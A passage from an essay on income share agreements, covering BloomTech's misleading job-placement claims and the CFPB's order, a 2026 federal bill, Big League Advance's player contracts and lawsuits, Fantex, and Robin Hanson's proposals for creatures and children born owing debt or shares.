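The school had already stopped offering ISAs in California in 2020 to get permission to operate there. It replaced them with instalment contracts that also took a percentage of income. The state's regulator then alleged that these contracts misled students by describing the debt as an educational loan that bankruptcy would not easily cancel, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CA DFPI exercises its new enforcement authority* (2021). Meanwhile, the school was telling students in other states that they would have no debt.

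### Advertised jobs and actual jobs

An ISA is only worth signing if the training leads to work, so BloomTech's job placement rate mattered as much as the percentage of income it took. From 2017 to 2019, BloomTech and its chief executive, Austen Allred, claimed that 86 percent of students found jobs within six months. The school later advertised a rate of at least 71 percent. Its private reports to investors, which used better methods, consistently showed about 50 percent. For 2020 graduates, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30 percent.

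Allred also tweeted that one group of students had a 100 percent placement rate, but he later admitted in a private message that the group was one person.

The school claimed that its instructors came from the world's top companies and universities. The CFPB found that the school relied partly on teaching assistants with little programming experience, whom it paid $15 an hour, and that many students complained that they had to teach themselves.

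### Selling the contracts

BloomTech sold many of its ISAs to investors soon after students signed them, usually for $7,000 to $10,000 each, although it told students, "We don't get paid until you do." It earned far more from these sales than from graduates' payments on the contracts it kept.

The prices buyers paid suggest that they expected results much closer to the private job figures than to the advertised ones. If half of graduates paid $24,000 each, the average contract would bring in $12,000. An investor who had to wait two years for the money and wanted a 10 percent annual return would pay about $9,900 for it. If 86 percent of graduates paid, the same investor would pay about $17,000.

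When a school sells a contract for $10,000, it keeps that money whether or not the student finds work. The investor now gains from the student's success but does not teach the course. The school still has some incentive to teach well, because investors will pay less for future contracts if too many graduates fail to find work. However, those results take a year or more to appear, and a fast-growing school can sell thousands of contracts in that time.

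Keeping the contracts would not have fully aligned the school's interests with its students' either. BloomTech's own staff acknowledged that it could become profitable by enrolling more students each month and placing fewer than half of them. Suppose a school that keeps its ISAs can place 70 percent of 1,000 students, or 45 percent of 2,000. If each successful graduate pays $24,000, the school collects $16.8 million from the small class and $21.6 million from the large one. The large class is more profitable as long as each extra student costs less than $4,800 to teach, even though its students are less likely to get jobs.

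An income share gives the funder a stake in its graduates' total earnings over a short period. This helps students, because a school that collects fixed tuition in advance has even less reason to care whether they find work. But it is a weaker promise than BloomTech's, and students could not see when the school had sold its stake. The same problem would arise if a creator sold its claim on a digital mind's earnings the day the mind began to run.

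The CFPB found BloomTech's promise of shared interests deceptive. It also found that BloomTech had committed the separate offence of abusive conduct by profiting from selling ISAs early while students relied on the school to act in their interests. The CFPB did not say that a school must keep its ISAs, and lenders often sell loans.

BloomTech had also left out a notice that the federal Holder Rule requires in such contracts. The notice lets a student raise the same complaints against whoever buys the contract as against the school. Without it, an investor may be able to demand payment for a course that the school never properly taught. The BloomTech case may have been the first enforcement action in which the CFPB cited the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB takes action against BloomTech, Inc. for ISAs that violate TILA* (2024).

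### The penalties and who got relief

The CFPB permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years. It fined the company $64,235 and Allred $100,000, and would have fined each of them $5 million if they had been able to pay. Neither admitted the findings.

The order cancelled the ISAs of people who had graduated at least a year earlier and had made no payment in the past year. It capped total payments at the upfront price for some others who had been paying but did not have a qualifying job that paid more than $70,000. Current students could withdraw and have their ISAs cancelled.

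However, the cancellations and reductions for graduates, which were the main remedy, applied only to ISAs that BloomTech still owned. Graduates whose contracts the school had sold got neither, even though the CFPB's complaint was partly about those sales. This seems to me the most troubling part of the case, because the sales had already removed the school's stake in those students' success.

### The law in December 2026

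The five-year order against Better Future Forward ended on 7 September 2026, unless the CFPB had accused the nonprofit of violating it. Most of the BloomTech order lasts until at least April 2029. BloomTech's ban has no end date, and Allred's lasts until 2034.

Since early 2025, the CFPB has dropped 23 pending cases and ended or weakened at least 23 settled ones, according to Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund's *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026). Neither ISA order was on that list in July. In August, the agency's case page, *BloomTech Inc. and Austen Allred* (2024), also showed no sign that the BloomTech order had ended early.

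New federal action against ISA sellers nevertheless looks unlikely. By July the CFPB had started only one new case under its current leadership. Lawyers on The Consumer Finance Podcast's *Federal Shake-Ups and the Rise of Income Share Agreements* (2026) said the agency was left with the few functions Congress requires of it. One related case remains open, the CFPB's 2018 suit against Future Income Payments, which offered advances on people's pensions. The suit alleges that the company falsely told customers these were not loans.

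It is unclear how much the Education Department still relies on its 2022 notice. Withdrawing the notice would not change much by itself, because it interprets the Truth in Lending Act, the main federal law on disclosing the cost of credit, and that law would still apply.

Apparently no leading court decision addresses whether an ISA is a loan, so the regulators' view rests on their own reading of the statutes, which a court could reject and a future CFPB could abandon. A company that marketed ISAs as "not a loan" today would take a considerable legal risk, though the CFPB is perhaps unlikely to act against it soon.

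States can still act. California's licensing decision doesn't depend on the CFPB, and New York's attorney general has continued consumer cases that the CFPB withdrew from.

### A bill that would give ISAs their own rules

In June 2026, senators from both parties introduced the *Outcomes-Based Financing (OBF) for Students Act*, and two members of the House introduced a matching bill. "Outcomes-based financing" covers both ISAs and loans whose payments depend on income. S. 136, a bill in the previous Congress, would also have given ISAs separate rules. The new bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

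The sponsors no longer argue that an ISA is not legally a loan. Their bill would add ISAs to the definition of private education loans and change many of the rules that apply to ISAs. The next table compares the bill's main terms with BloomTech's contract. The dollar value of the income threshold comes from the careers company Prentus.

| | BloomTech's ISA | The 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income | 17% | At most 20%, counting all such contracts together |
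| Income threshold | $50,000 | At least 250% of the poverty line, about $39,900 in 2026 |
| Longest duration | 5 years | 30 years, with at most 240 monthly payments |
| After a missed payment | The whole $30,000 cap falls due | Only the missed payments are due |
| Leaving early | Pay up to the cap | Same, unless a state requires a cheaper exit |

The bill would allow the income percentage, income threshold and length of BloomTech's ISAs. Its ban on demanding the full payment cap after a missed payment would have made a large difference to BloomTech's graduates. But the bill would not stop schools from selling their ISAs to investors.

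The bill would also end the obligation if the student died or became permanently disabled, and would give the funder no control over how the student lives or works. For people who earn up to 350 percent of the poverty line, or about $55,900, it would limit the annual percentage rate to 8 percentage points above the government's ten-year borrowing rate. The sponsors' summary, Senator Todd Young's *Outcomes-Based Financing (OBF) for Students Act Section-by-Section*, put that limit at about 12 percent at the time. The bill would set no such limit for higher earners, and it would override state usury laws unless a state specifically decided otherwise.

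### Loan rules or separate rules

The case for ordinary loan rules is partly about how sellers have behaved. In *Income Share Agreements and the DFPI*, a memo from a consumer law centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Bulger and Lewis (2021) argue that ISAs are loans and that providers deny this to avoid regulation. They accuse providers of deceptive marketing, illegal prepayment penalties and, in some cases, apparent racial discrimination. BloomTech's record, which became fully known only later, strongly supports the charge of deceptive marketing.

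A simpler argument for treating ISAs as loans is that students usually choose between the two, and can compare them only if both sellers describe their costs in the same terms. Also, if lenders could escape the rules by forgiving payments in bad years, many would add a forgiveness clause that rarely took effect.

The case for separate rules is that some loan rules fit ISAs badly. The BloomTech table shows that the true annual percentage rate could be anything from −100 to about 22 percent, so a single figure is of little use to a student. The bill would require a similar table with at least ten levels of income. State laws that require equal instalments make no sense for a contract whose payments are meant to vary.

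Calling an ISA a student loan may leave its holder worse off in bankruptcy, because current law lets a person cancel student loans only by proving "undue hardship". In 2021, the CFPB addressed this by requiring Better Future Forward to continue its practice of not opposing students who sought to cancel their ISAs in bankruptcy. The bill would let people cancel ISAs as easily as ordinary consumer debts.

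Supporters also point to the new limits on federal loans. In *New Legislation Would Expand Student Access to Affordable Education Financing*, Jobs for the Future warns that students who turn to private lenders instead will mostly face fixed payments, which can become unmanageable after a period of unemployment. But BloomTech also sought out students with few alternatives, so the protections become more important as the market grows.

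I find the argument for separate disclosures convincing, but I am only partly convinced by the argument for exempting ISAs from the prepayment rule. Even a fund that relies on its high earners does not need to charge someone who leaves in the first month as much as someone who leaves in the eighth year. The bill describes a reasonable compromise: a student could leave at any time by paying the amount financed plus interest at a maximum rate disclosed in advance. The bill lets each state decide whether to require this, but I think it would work better as a national rule.

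Another provision of the bill, which deserves more scrutiny than it has had, would let funders set prices using the past earnings of people from the same college or course, if the method is statistically sound. This reduces adverse selection, as Purdue's prices by subject did, but it could also mean worse terms for students at colleges whose graduates earn less because employers discriminate against them.

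The bill protects only natural persons, so it would not cover a digital mind that owed part of its income. Better disclosure would do little for such a mind anyway, because disclosure helps only those who can decide whether to sign. The protections worth copying are those that don't depend on that decision, such as the income threshold, the limit on the share of income, the fixed end date and the ban on demanding the full amount at once after a missed payment.

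## Investors who buy a share of a young athlete's earnings

Big League Advance (BLA), an American investment firm now called Big League Advantage, buys a percentage of a baseball player's future earnings. Unlike Purdue and BloomTech, which capped what a successful graduate could owe, BLA sets no cap, so its stake is closer to uncapped equity in one person than any student funder's has been.

Michael Schwimer, a former Philadelphia Phillies pitcher, founded the firm in 2016. It mostly signs players in the minor leagues, the lower professional leagues where major league teams develop young players. Pay there is low and few players move up. Schwimer says he refereed basketball games and babysat to get by as a minor leaguer.

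### What a player sells

BLA sets a price for each 1 percent of a player's future earnings. The player can't negotiate the price, but he decides how much to sell, from 1 to 15 percent. At $50,000 per percent, he would get $250,000 for selling 5 percent. If he never reaches the major leagues, he keeps the money and owes nothing, according to Cooley (2025), the law firm that represents BLA. More than 700 athletes have signed.

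The fullest account of the terms is Salas (2025), *Caught Looking! Using K Law to ꓘ Big League Advantage's Unconscionable Contracts*, a law review note that draws on contracts made public by two lawsuits. The contracts last 25 years and cover the top leagues in the United States, Japan and South Korea. The percentage applies to salary, bonuses and later pay from coaching or broadcasting. Players owe another 2.5 percent of what they earn from their name and image, and those who reach the majors must autograph up to 100 items a year for the firm.

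These contracts also contain an exception to the promise that failed players owe nothing. A player who retires within two years of signing, for any reason except injury, has to repay the advance minus anything he has already paid. The clause stops players from taking the money and quitting, an extreme form of moral hazard. But it could also apply to a 20-year-old who quits because he realizes he isn't good enough.

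Prices vary widely. Mark Zagunis, an outfielder who had played in college, received $206,661 for 14 percent of his earnings, or about $15,000 per percent. Francisco Mejía, a catcher from the Dominican Republic, got $36,000 per percent, and Fernando Tatis Jr., now a star with the San Diego Padres, got $200,000 per percent. BLA later sued Zagunis for missed payments and won by default.

### One star and eighty failures

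"If we lose money on 80% of our investments, we're in great shape," Schwimer said in FanGraphs' *The CEO of Big League Advance Makes His Case*. To see how that can be true, suppose an investor pays 100 players $300,000 each, or $30 million in all, for 10 percent of their earnings.

| Number of players | Career earnings of each | Each pays | Investor collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Never reach the majors | $0 | $0 |
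| 15 | $4 million | $400,000 | $6 million |
| 4 | $40 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| 1 | $340 million | $34 million | $34 million |

The investor collects $56 million. If the money arrives ten years after the advances, the return is about 6.4 percent a year. Without the one star, the investor collects $22 million and loses $8 million.

BLA's real results may be just as lopsided. Its first fund put $26 million into 77 players, an average of about $338,000 each. Tatis's current contract with the Padres would bring the firm $34 million by itself.

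A cap would mainly reduce what the investor collects from the top row of earners, so the investor would have to offer every player less. The next table shows the most the investor could pay each player for the same 10 percent of earnings and still get a 6.4 percent return.

| Cap on each player's payments | Investor collects | Price offered to each player |
|---|---|---|
| None | $56 million | $300,000 |
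| $10 million | $32 million | about $171,000 |
| $4 million | $26 million | about $139,000 |
| $1 million | $11 million | about $59,000 |

Investors could not break even under a cap of 2.5 times the advance, like Purdue's. Only 20 players in 100 pay anything, so investors would get back at most 50 cents on the dollar.

A $10 million cap saves the star $24 million and lowers every player's advance by about $129,000. Most of these players will never earn a major league salary, and they lose that money so that a star with $340 million can keep more of it. A player who doesn't know how his career will turn out would probably prefer no cap, which is a good argument for uncapped shares. Schwimer has also said that limiting the multiple his firm can earn could ruin the business.

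But the argument assumes that the investor passes its gains on to the players through higher prices. Schwimer and his investors once said they expected at least 30 percent a year for 20 years, according to *Big League Loan Sharks*, a critical blog post by indebt. In the example, an investor who insisted on 30 percent would pay only about $41,000 for the same share without a cap. Competition between investors therefore matters at least as much to players as a cap does.

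Someone who paid to create many digital minds, expecting most to earn little, would face the same trade-off. A low cap would protect the few that prospered, but it might also deter anyone from paying to create the others.

### Francisco Mejía's lawsuit

Mejía signed three contracts in 2016 and received $360,000 for 10 percent of his earnings. In February 2018 he sued to get out of them. He had the equivalent of a ninth-grade education, spoke only Spanish, and needed money for his sick mother's treatment. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, he said he had not understood how much of his future he was giving up. He also said the lawyer who supposedly represented him was working for BLA.

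Schwimer gave FanGraphs a very different account. He said Mejía chose his own lawyers, BLA never paid them, and someone explained the terms in Spanish. He also said the first deal was $100,000 for 3 percent, and that Mejía came back twice to ask for more. According to Salas, both sides agree in their court papers that no translator was present when Mejía signed the second contract. Both accounts could be true if a Spanish-speaking employee of the firm explained the contract, but that would not be independent advice.

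Schwimer also said the relationship soured after the 2017 season, when Mejía cited a rival's offer and asked for $500,000 for one more percent, about 14 times what he had accepted per percent a year earlier. BLA refused that price, though Schwimer said it might have bought up to 2 percent more at a much higher valuation than before. If this is right, Mejía's urgent need for cash in 2016 cost him a lot of money, because he sold most of his 10 percent just before its value rose.

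He dropped the case after six months, apologised publicly and agreed to pay part of BLA's legal fees. No court ruled on his claims, and his apology is weak evidence of who was right because it was part of ending the lawsuit.

### Fernando Tatis Jr.'s lawsuit

Tatis was an 18-year-old minor leaguer living in the Dominican Republic when he signed in 2017. BLA paid him $2 million for 10 percent of his baseball earnings over 25 years, according to Courthouse News' *Tatís strikes out in fight against contract signed as a teen*. In 2021 the Padres gave him a 14-year, $340 million contract, so he owes BLA $34 million on that contract alone, 17 times what it paid him. If the Padres paid him in equal yearly amounts from 2021, BLA's return would be about 42 percent a year.

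Tatis stopped paying in 2024. BLA began arbitration that September, as the contract allowed, and he sued in San Diego the following June. According to Times of San Diego (2026), he alleged in his complaint that Schwimer and colleagues talked mainly about quick access to a large sum of money at a restaurant dinner, and did not explain the legal implications or mention that the firm had no lending licence. Tatis argued that the deal was an illegal loan under California's consumer protection laws. He said he was also fighting for younger players who don't yet know how to protect themselves.

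BLA replied that it had made an investment. The arbitrator, retired New York judge Anthony Carpinello, agreed in September 2025. "If he failed to make it to the Major Leagues he owed nothing," he wrote of Tatis, as quoted in Front Office Sports' *Arbitrator Says Fernando Tatis Jr. Must Pay Big League Advance Millions*. Sellers of student income share agreements had made much the same argument. Carpinello ordered Tatis to pay about $3.74 million, mostly for missed payments.

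In May 2026 Judge Judy Bae upheld the award. She ruled that Tatis should have challenged the contract's legality before the arbitration began, according to Front Office Sports' *Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback* (2026). His lawyer said he had raised the point as a defence in the arbitration, which BLA's lawyer denied. The judge did not decide whether the contract was fair, but she accepted that California law applied. Tatis's lawyers say she also found that BLA could count as a lender. They said they planned to appeal.

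BLA has won the money it was owed so far, but largely because Tatis sued too late. A player who made the same argument in time could still win, particularly in California.

### Fantex and the public market

Fantex, a company in San Francisco, tried to sell this kind of investment to the public. It paid professional athletes a one-time fee for a percentage of all their future earnings, on and off the field, "in perpetuity", according to Fortune (2015). Fortune (2013) reported that the company had announced that year that it would pay the running back Arian Foster $10 million for 20 percent of his earnings. But the first shares it sold, in April 2014, were tied to another football player, Vernon Davis, who had agreed to give up 10 percent of his earnings for $4 million.

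If Fantex could not sell enough shares to cover the fee, it called off the deal. Buyers owned stock in Fantex that was meant to follow the value of Davis's contract, but they did not own any part of Davis or the contract itself. They could therefore lose money if either he or Fantex did badly.

Public demand seems to have been weak. Fantex's parent company and people connected with it bought about 59 percent of the shares in its first six offerings, according to figures Fantex (2016) gave to regulators. In July 2016 Fantex bought those shares back for between $2.14 and $13.74 each, having sold them for $10. Four of the six stocks were bought back for less than $10, including Davis's at $3.65. These prices exclude any dividends.

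Fantex then put contracts with many athletes into one portfolio and privately sold $59.3 million of units in it. The parent company and some of its directors bought more than half.

Bundling makes sense for investors because one athlete's injury then matters much less. An athlete has only one career and cannot spread his risk this way, so he has a good reason to sell part of his future earnings. Fantex raised fewer worries about consent than BLA does. Davis already had an NFL salary and endorsements when he signed, so he could compare the offer with what he was earning.

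### Age, advice and urgent need

Tatis was legally an adult at 18, but the contract he signed runs until he is in his forties, and few 18-year-olds can judge what such a promise will cost. He did have an unusual adviser in his father, who had played 11 seasons in the major leagues. Tatis later called the deal "just a family decision". Mejía had a stronger case on almost every point except the size of the sums.

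Good advice is especially important because BLA probably knows more about a player's prospects than he does. BLA has a statistical model built to find overlooked players, which reverses the adverse selection problem in student contracts. Schwimer told FanGraphs that players all believe they will be "hall of famers". A player who believes that should find the price too low, so those who sell anyway may need the money. Schwimer also wanted to keep prices confidential, partly to stop players from basing their bids on what others had received. That makes it harder for a player to tell whether his offer is good.

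Venable's *From Prospect to Payday*, a law firm's advice to investors after the Tatis ruling, recommends translated contracts, examples of possible payouts, time to think and an independent lawyer, possibly at the investor's expense. Delaware, whose law governs the two public contracts, nearly required some of this. A 2019 bill would have required a contract in a language the athlete spoke fluently, limited the share to 15 percent and excluded income earned after the athlete's career. Both chambers passed it, but the governor never signed it. An earlier version, the Delaware General Assembly's *Professional Athlete Funding Act*, would also have protected investors by declaring that contracts which met its rules were not loans and not unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce.

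A player's urgent need for money is harder to fix with paperwork. Salas compares BLA's players to the crew of the *Richmond*, a whaling ship wrecked in the Bering Strait in the nineteenth century. The crews of three other ships rescued the men and bought their cargo of whale oil far below the market price. In *Post v. Jones*, the Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale because the rescuers had taken advantage of people with no alternative, but it still gave the rescuers a share of the cargo's value as compensation.

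The comparison suits Mejía better than Tatis. Mejía needed money for his mother's treatment and may have had no other buyer, while Tatis could have kept playing without the $2 million. The Court's remedy of reducing an excessive share to a fair one would do less damage than canceling BLA's contracts entirely, which is what Salas wants. Only successful players have a reason to sue, so cancellation would leave investors with their losses and take away the gains that cover them. Future players would then get lower offers, just as they would under a cap.

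Salas also imagines a player who receives $200,000 for 10 percent of his earnings, goes on to earn $30 million and pays BLA 15 times the advance. This example does not prove the contract unfair, because it considers only a player who succeeded. His other complaints are stronger because they concern faults already present at signing. For example, the claim on coaching income appears in the definitions near the end of the contract, where a player could easily miss it.

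A contract is fair if the price matched the odds when both sides signed it, even if it looks terrible years later. If Tatis had faced only two possibilities, the $340 million contract or no major league career, $2 million would have been a fair price, ignoring interest, for about a 1 in 17 chance of getting the contract. If his chances in 2017 were much better than that, he sold for too little. BLA's forecast from that year would be the best evidence, but Schwimer has declined to explain how the firm's model works.

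## Robin Hanson's proposals for children and creatures born owing debt or shares

In the cases so far, funders made offers to people who already existed, nearly all of them adults. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using the same kind of financing earlier, when someone is deciding whether to create a person. Over thirty years he has applied the idea to copied minds, factory-made creatures, toddlers and ordinary babies.

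Hanson began with emulated brains, which he called uploads. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagines an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. The copy would start with no possessions and borrow the price of its own brain and body. Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree if she expects the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and still have a life worth living. A footnote adds that the funding could involve more risk sharing than a simple loan, "more like a joint investment".

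### Seven ways to pay a maker

Hanson discusses the idea most fully in *How to Pay to Exist*, on Overcoming Bias. The post had appeared by 4 September 2010, when another blog discussed it in *Hanson: Who should exist? And who pays?* (2010). Hanson assumes that many competing factories can make many kinds of creature, by brain emulation or genetic engineering, and can give each one whatever debts or rights they like. He proposes that a creature should exist if it would want to exist and can pay for itself. He lists seven ways for a factory to recover the money it spends on a creature before that creature produces anything.

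| Method | How the maker gets paid | Hanson's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery | The maker controls the creature, or sells that control | Simple and robust, but weakens the creature's incentive to be productive |
| Debt | The creature repays its creation cost on a schedule | Inflexible payments can destroy creatures needlessly |
| Stock | Other people own shares in the creature's income | Payments adjust to changing conditions |
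| Contract | The creature works towards a goal of the maker's other than money | Courts must be able to monitor its effort |
| Gratitude | The creature strongly prefers to repay its maker | The maker can build this preference in or teach it |
| Shared goals | The creature wants roughly what the maker wants | Suits makers with broad goals that they can delegate |
| Reproduction | The maker wants to make and support creatures like itself | Can sustain itself, and is what humans mostly rely on |

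Makers could mix these methods. Hanson doesn't claim to know which mixture would be most profitable, but he doubts that slavery would dominate in the long run.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) disagrees and expects a large majority of emulated minds to be slaves in effect. An owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, find out what they can achieve under extreme threats, and demand the same from all the others. Owners could also choose docile people to copy. The productivity of slave farms in the American South gives this view some support. Caplan doubts that such minds would be conscious, so the prospect doesn't trouble him. One of his readers, Peter McCluskey, replied that emulated minds might live through three or four years between an owner's daily inspections, so the owner would have about as much control over them as a shipowner has over a ship on a long voyage.

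### A bad year under debt and under stock

Hanson's factory could repossess a creature that misses its payments, which Friedman's student lender could not do to a graduate. The creature may be sold into slavery or "recycled", which presumably means its owner ends it and reuses the parts.

Suppose a creature costs $20,000 to make, and its maker wants that back over ten years with 7 percent interest, which comes to $2,848 a year. After paying for its own upkeep, the creature has $8,000 left in a good year and $2,000 in a bad one. If the first year is bad, it falls $848 short. A strict creditor would then destroy a creature that still earns more than it costs to run, and would lose the later payments. Hanson notes that lenders could reduce this waste by adjusting payments to market conditions, which would make the debt more like stock.

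If good and bad years are equally common, a shareholder can collect the same average amount by taking 57 percent of the creature's income after upkeep. The creature survives both years, paying about $1,140 in the bad one and $4,560 in the good one.

Stock also leaves the creature some reason to work, because the creature keeps $43 of each extra $100 it earns, while a slave keeps nothing. Under the debt, it would keep the whole $100 once it had made the year's payment, so stock gives it more incentive to work than slavery does but less than a debt it can afford. The stockholders' 57 percent share is also far higher than anything Purdue charged, so moral hazard should be correspondingly stronger.

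Hanson defines the shares as claims on income after debts and certain expenses, which resembles an income threshold if upkeep counts as an expense. He says shareholders might vote to exercise "limited control rights", but doesn't specify the limits. A creature's shareholders might want to vote on which job it takes, what it may deduct as upkeep, or whether to copy it. Even narrow voting rights would give investors more control than Friedman's "partial slavery", which left graduates free to choose their own work.

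### Would creatures own almost nothing?

Hanson predicts that most new creatures would "own little surplus relative to their cost". Suppose a creature's upkeep costs $10,000 a year and its wage is $20,000. The factory that makes it needs $2,848 a year to break even but can claim up to $10,000, because a mind that doesn't exist yet can't go to a rival factory with better terms. The only limit is that the creature must want to exist. High profits then attract other factories, which make more workers of the same kind until the wage falls to $12,848, at which point the factory only breaks even and the creature keeps nothing beyond its upkeep. This competition benefits whoever hires the creatures or buys what they make.

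Hanson gave Gizmodo a similar formula for the wages of emulated minds. In it, the wage for a job falls to the cost of the computer hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive minds to compete for that kind of work. Training that costs $1 million would add $10,000 per copy if there are 100 copies and $100 per copy if there are 10,000.

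Hanson's 1994 essay describes some ways wages could stay up. A family of copies might decide centrally how many more to make, as a software company limits supply to protect its price. Most people would also refuse to make copies of themselves for a life at subsistence level. But a single capable lawyer willing to live that way could fill the market with copies, so Hanson expects the least demanding minds to set the wage.

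Today's children are an exception. Hanson believes that nearly all people in rich countries gain far more from existing than they cost to create. They keep that surplus partly because the law stops parents from claiming it, and partly because nobody can produce a million trained adults in a month. A creature that took 20 years to grow would face much less competition from copies.

The law could preserve a surplus for digital minds too. If each mind had to keep at least $5,000 a year beyond its upkeep, factories would stop making more when the wage reached $17,848, so fewer minds would exist but each would own something. Hanson accepts that minimum wages could raise the pay of emulated minds, although factories might move to countries without them. His prediction therefore seems sound if anyone can copy the software cheaply and the maker chooses the terms, but much weaker if either condition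 fails. It is also only about wealth, and a mind with no savings might still enjoy its life.

### Selling shares in toddlers

In a 2009 newspaper article, Daniel A. Epstein proposed letting investors buy shares in children's future earnings. His example was a toddler whose mother works two jobs and can't afford good child care. The toddler would sell a percentage of her later income in return for a child care coupon. Epstein cited the economist James Heckman's estimate that educating young children returns 17 percent a year. Part of that return comes from lower social costs, such as those of crime, and an investor can't collect those savings from the child. Epstein therefore wanted the government to pay investors for them through tax credits.

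Hanson replied in *Pro “Slavery” OpEd*, an Overcoming Bias post that he last added to on 7 June 2009. He was defending the idea, so the quotation marks in the title matter. He thought it would improve on the status quo and that some kinds of "slavery" in this sense could be efficient and good. But he expected observers to praise the first payments to poor families and then, a few decades later, to denounce the children's obligations as exploitative and even racist. He would have been reluctant to invest for the long term because he thought the political pressure to free the children would be irresistible.

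Even a modest risk of cancellation would be expensive over such a long wait. If investors see a 3 percent chance each year that the government will cancel the contracts, a payment due in 20 years is worth only 54 percent of what it would be without that risk, so the child would have to sell nearly twice as large a share for the same coupon.

Later events only partly support him. Australia cut student debts by a fifth, American regulators cancelled some of BloomTech's contracts, and Yale released its borrowers under pressure from them. But Britain's threshold freeze made graduates pay more, and the arbitrator and judge in the Tatis case enforced a contract that Tatis had signed at 18. People would probably have much more sympathy for someone whose contract was signed for them when they were two.

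Isegoria's *A Share in Children's Success* (2009), another blog's response to Epstein, raised the problem of adverse selection. It predicted that investors would charge students very different rates based on their test scores and career goals, and that voters would not accept this. A toddler has neither test scores nor career goals, so investors would probably judge her by her family. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that men earn more than women on average, so boys would attract more investment than girls with the same abilities.

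Other readers, in the comments on Overcoming Bias, worried that parents would "loot" their children by selling a share and spending the money on themselves. Education vouchers would reduce this risk, though parents could still use them to replace money they would have spent on the child anyway. A more promising suggestion was that the parents, rather than the child, should owe the investor a fraction of the child's earnings. A grown child who had received a good education might then choose to help them pay. This would bind only the people who signed, but parents, especially poor ones, would be more likely to default.

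### Debts to parents and the regret market

Hanson extended the idea from child care to birth in Overcoming Bias' *Robust Efficient Fertility* (24 May 2024, according to his list in Overcoming Bias' *My Fertility Posts*). Under his proposal, parents could have a child who owed them a debt or a fraction of the child's income, and could sell that claim to raise money for the child's upbringing. Hanson argues that because the law bans such deals, people have children only when they are willing to give life as a gift, so too few children are born.

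*Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility* (Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2013) analyses the same market failure formally. An unborn child can't sign a contract to repay its parents, and once it is born it has no reason to. In the paper's simplest example, people get no pleasure from having children and have no claim on what their children earn. Nobody has a child, so when these people are old there are no workers, and their savings are useless. If parents can claim enough of a child's wages to cover the cost of raising it, people have children and are better off.

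Real parents usually care about their children, and the full model allows for this. Fertility is inefficiently low only when parents want to take more from their children, or give them less, than the law allows. Parents who already want to leave money to their children are unaffected.

"Inefficient" also has a technical meaning here, which the paper defines by two standards. The first compares only people who exist under both arrangements, so it leaves out a child who exists only because of the deal. The second includes that child but requires an assumption about how good or bad it is never to be born. Neither standard measures whether the terms are fair to the child.

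Hanson's safeguard is a betting market. Parents would publish the proposed deal, and anyone could bet on whether the child, as an adult, would say they would have preferred not to exist. The deal could go ahead only if the market put the chance below 10 percent. His reason for that figure is that the harm of an existence someone regrets is unlikely to be more than nine times the gain from one they don't regret. With a 10 percent chance of regret, nine good outcomes accompany each bad one, so expected gains and harms are equal when the harm is nine times as large:

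0.9 × gain = 0.1 × harm

The cutoff depends heavily on that ratio.

| How many times larger the harm is than the gain | Chance of regret at which they balance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Hanson expects markets to put the risk above 10 percent so rarely that the markets may not be worth running. He may be right about babies in rich countries, but his own prediction about factory-made creatures suggests more caution. If makers take nearly everything a creature earns, the gain from an average life could be much smaller, while the harm of a miserable one stays the same. A 10 percent limit would then be too high.

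### A share of the child's taxes

Since most people find these deals abhorrent, Hanson also offers a milder version. The government would give parents a right to a fixed percentage of the taxes their child later pays, and parents could sell this right to investors. The child would pay the same taxes as anyone else. Parents whose children were likely to earn more could sell their rights for more, as they could with a private income share. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt find that birth subsidies funded by government debt and taxes can also correct the failure in their model, but that an ordinary state pension can't, because it doesn't reward parents for having children who will later pay into it.

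In *Four Uses For Personal Tax Assets* (Overcoming Bias, October 2023), Hanson adds that investors need no control over the taxpayer, the amount due or its collection. The government could hand over the rights when the child grows up and starts paying tax, or release some earlier to help with the cost of parenting.

Hanson says the plan costs the government nothing now and brings a net gain later. The gain depends on how many births the plan causes. If 100 children would be born anyway and the plan leads to ten more, the government gains the taxes of ten people but gives away a percentage of the taxes of all 110. It breaks even at about 9 percent, before counting the public services the extra ten will use. Hanson accepts that the percentage should depend on the fraction of births the plan causes.

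Such a right might not be worth much to new parents. Robin Hanson's September 2023 Overcoming Bias post, *Can Govt Debt Solve Fertility?*, gives the average federal tax bill as $13,400 a year. If a child pays that amount for 40 years from the age of 25, and investors want a return of 3 percent above inflation, the payments are worth about $152,000 at birth. A 9 percent share would sell for less than $14,000. Hanson also suggests that the United States should be willing to pay $300,000 or more for each extra child, based on what the government has promised to spend per citizen. One reader objected that he had ignored the interest on money that arrives decades later. On these figures the objection is strong, though growth in pay would narrow the gap.

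Even this version creates some pressure to control the taxpayer. In an earlier plan, *Sell Tax Rights To Make Agents* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson proposed auctioning the right to a newborn's future income taxes. The buyer would gain by helping the child to a successful career, but could use only persuasion. He recognised that some taxpayers might threaten to ruin their own careers, or to emigrate, until the owner sold them the rights cheaply. He proposed treating this as fraud, with large penalties, and perhaps barring emigrants who stopped paying from ever returning. A court would have to decide whether someone took a badly paid job because they liked it or to lower the price of the rights to their taxes.

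### The objection that nobody should be born owing

Hanson reports that some libertarians consider it a basic ethical fact that nobody should be born with debt, stock or physical restraints. He suspects this view is "merely arrogant presumption" in favour of current customs. He also argues that any other process would either leave out creatures who could have paid for themselves or create some who burden others.

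A third possibility is that every mind pays its full cost and still keeps some of its earnings, as in the example with the $5,000 minimum. The minimum prevents the creation of some minds who could have paid their full cost with nothing left over, but it doesn't make anyone a burden. Hanson's argument also supports too much, because if being created is enough to justify a 10 percent share, it can justify a 90 percent share, or slavery, for any creature that would still rather exist.

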